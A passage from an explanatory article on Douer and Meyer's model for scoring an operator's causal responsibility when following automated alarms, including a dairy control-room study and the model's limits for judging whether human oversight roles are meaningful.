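|---|---|
| Always | 0 |
| 99% of the time | 0.08 |
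| 90% of the time | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time | 1 |

In Douer and Meyer's model, an operator who departs from the alarm in only 10% of cases already scores almost one half. The score doesn't measure whether those departures were wise, and someone who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin would score 1. The model also assumes that no random noise enters the system, so any remaining uncertainty counts as the person's own contribution, although real operators sometimes press the wrong button.

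The calculation can score an ideal operator as well as a real one, and comparing the two scores is more informative than either alone. If even an ideal operator would always follow the alarm, a real one who followed it and had an accident did what the available information supported. If an ideal operator would have scored 0.47 and the real one scored 0, the real one could have contributed to the decision but did not. An investigator would then ask whether the cause was excessive trust, lack of time or an order not to interfere.

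*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model to a common fault in a dairy factory's control room. The automation was much better than the operators at detecting the fault, so an ideal operator would always have followed it and had zero causal responsibility. Managers still held the operators considerably more responsible than that. They could therefore have blamed an operator for an accident that followed from correctly trusting the equipment, much as Elish feared.

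The study covered one kind of event in one factory and is presented as a proof of concept. The model also measures causal contribution rather than duty, so an employee whose job is to check every alarm, but who approves them all without looking, would score 0 and could still be at fault. If the ideal operator scores 0, even a perfect reviewer with the same information would change nothing, which warns a regulator that the oversight role may be a formality. The deployer would then have to give the reviewer better information or rely on another safeguard.

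The score is also an average over many decisions, calculated on the assumption that conditions stay the same. A company can use it to help decide whether an operator has a real role, but not to divide the responsibility for a single accident.
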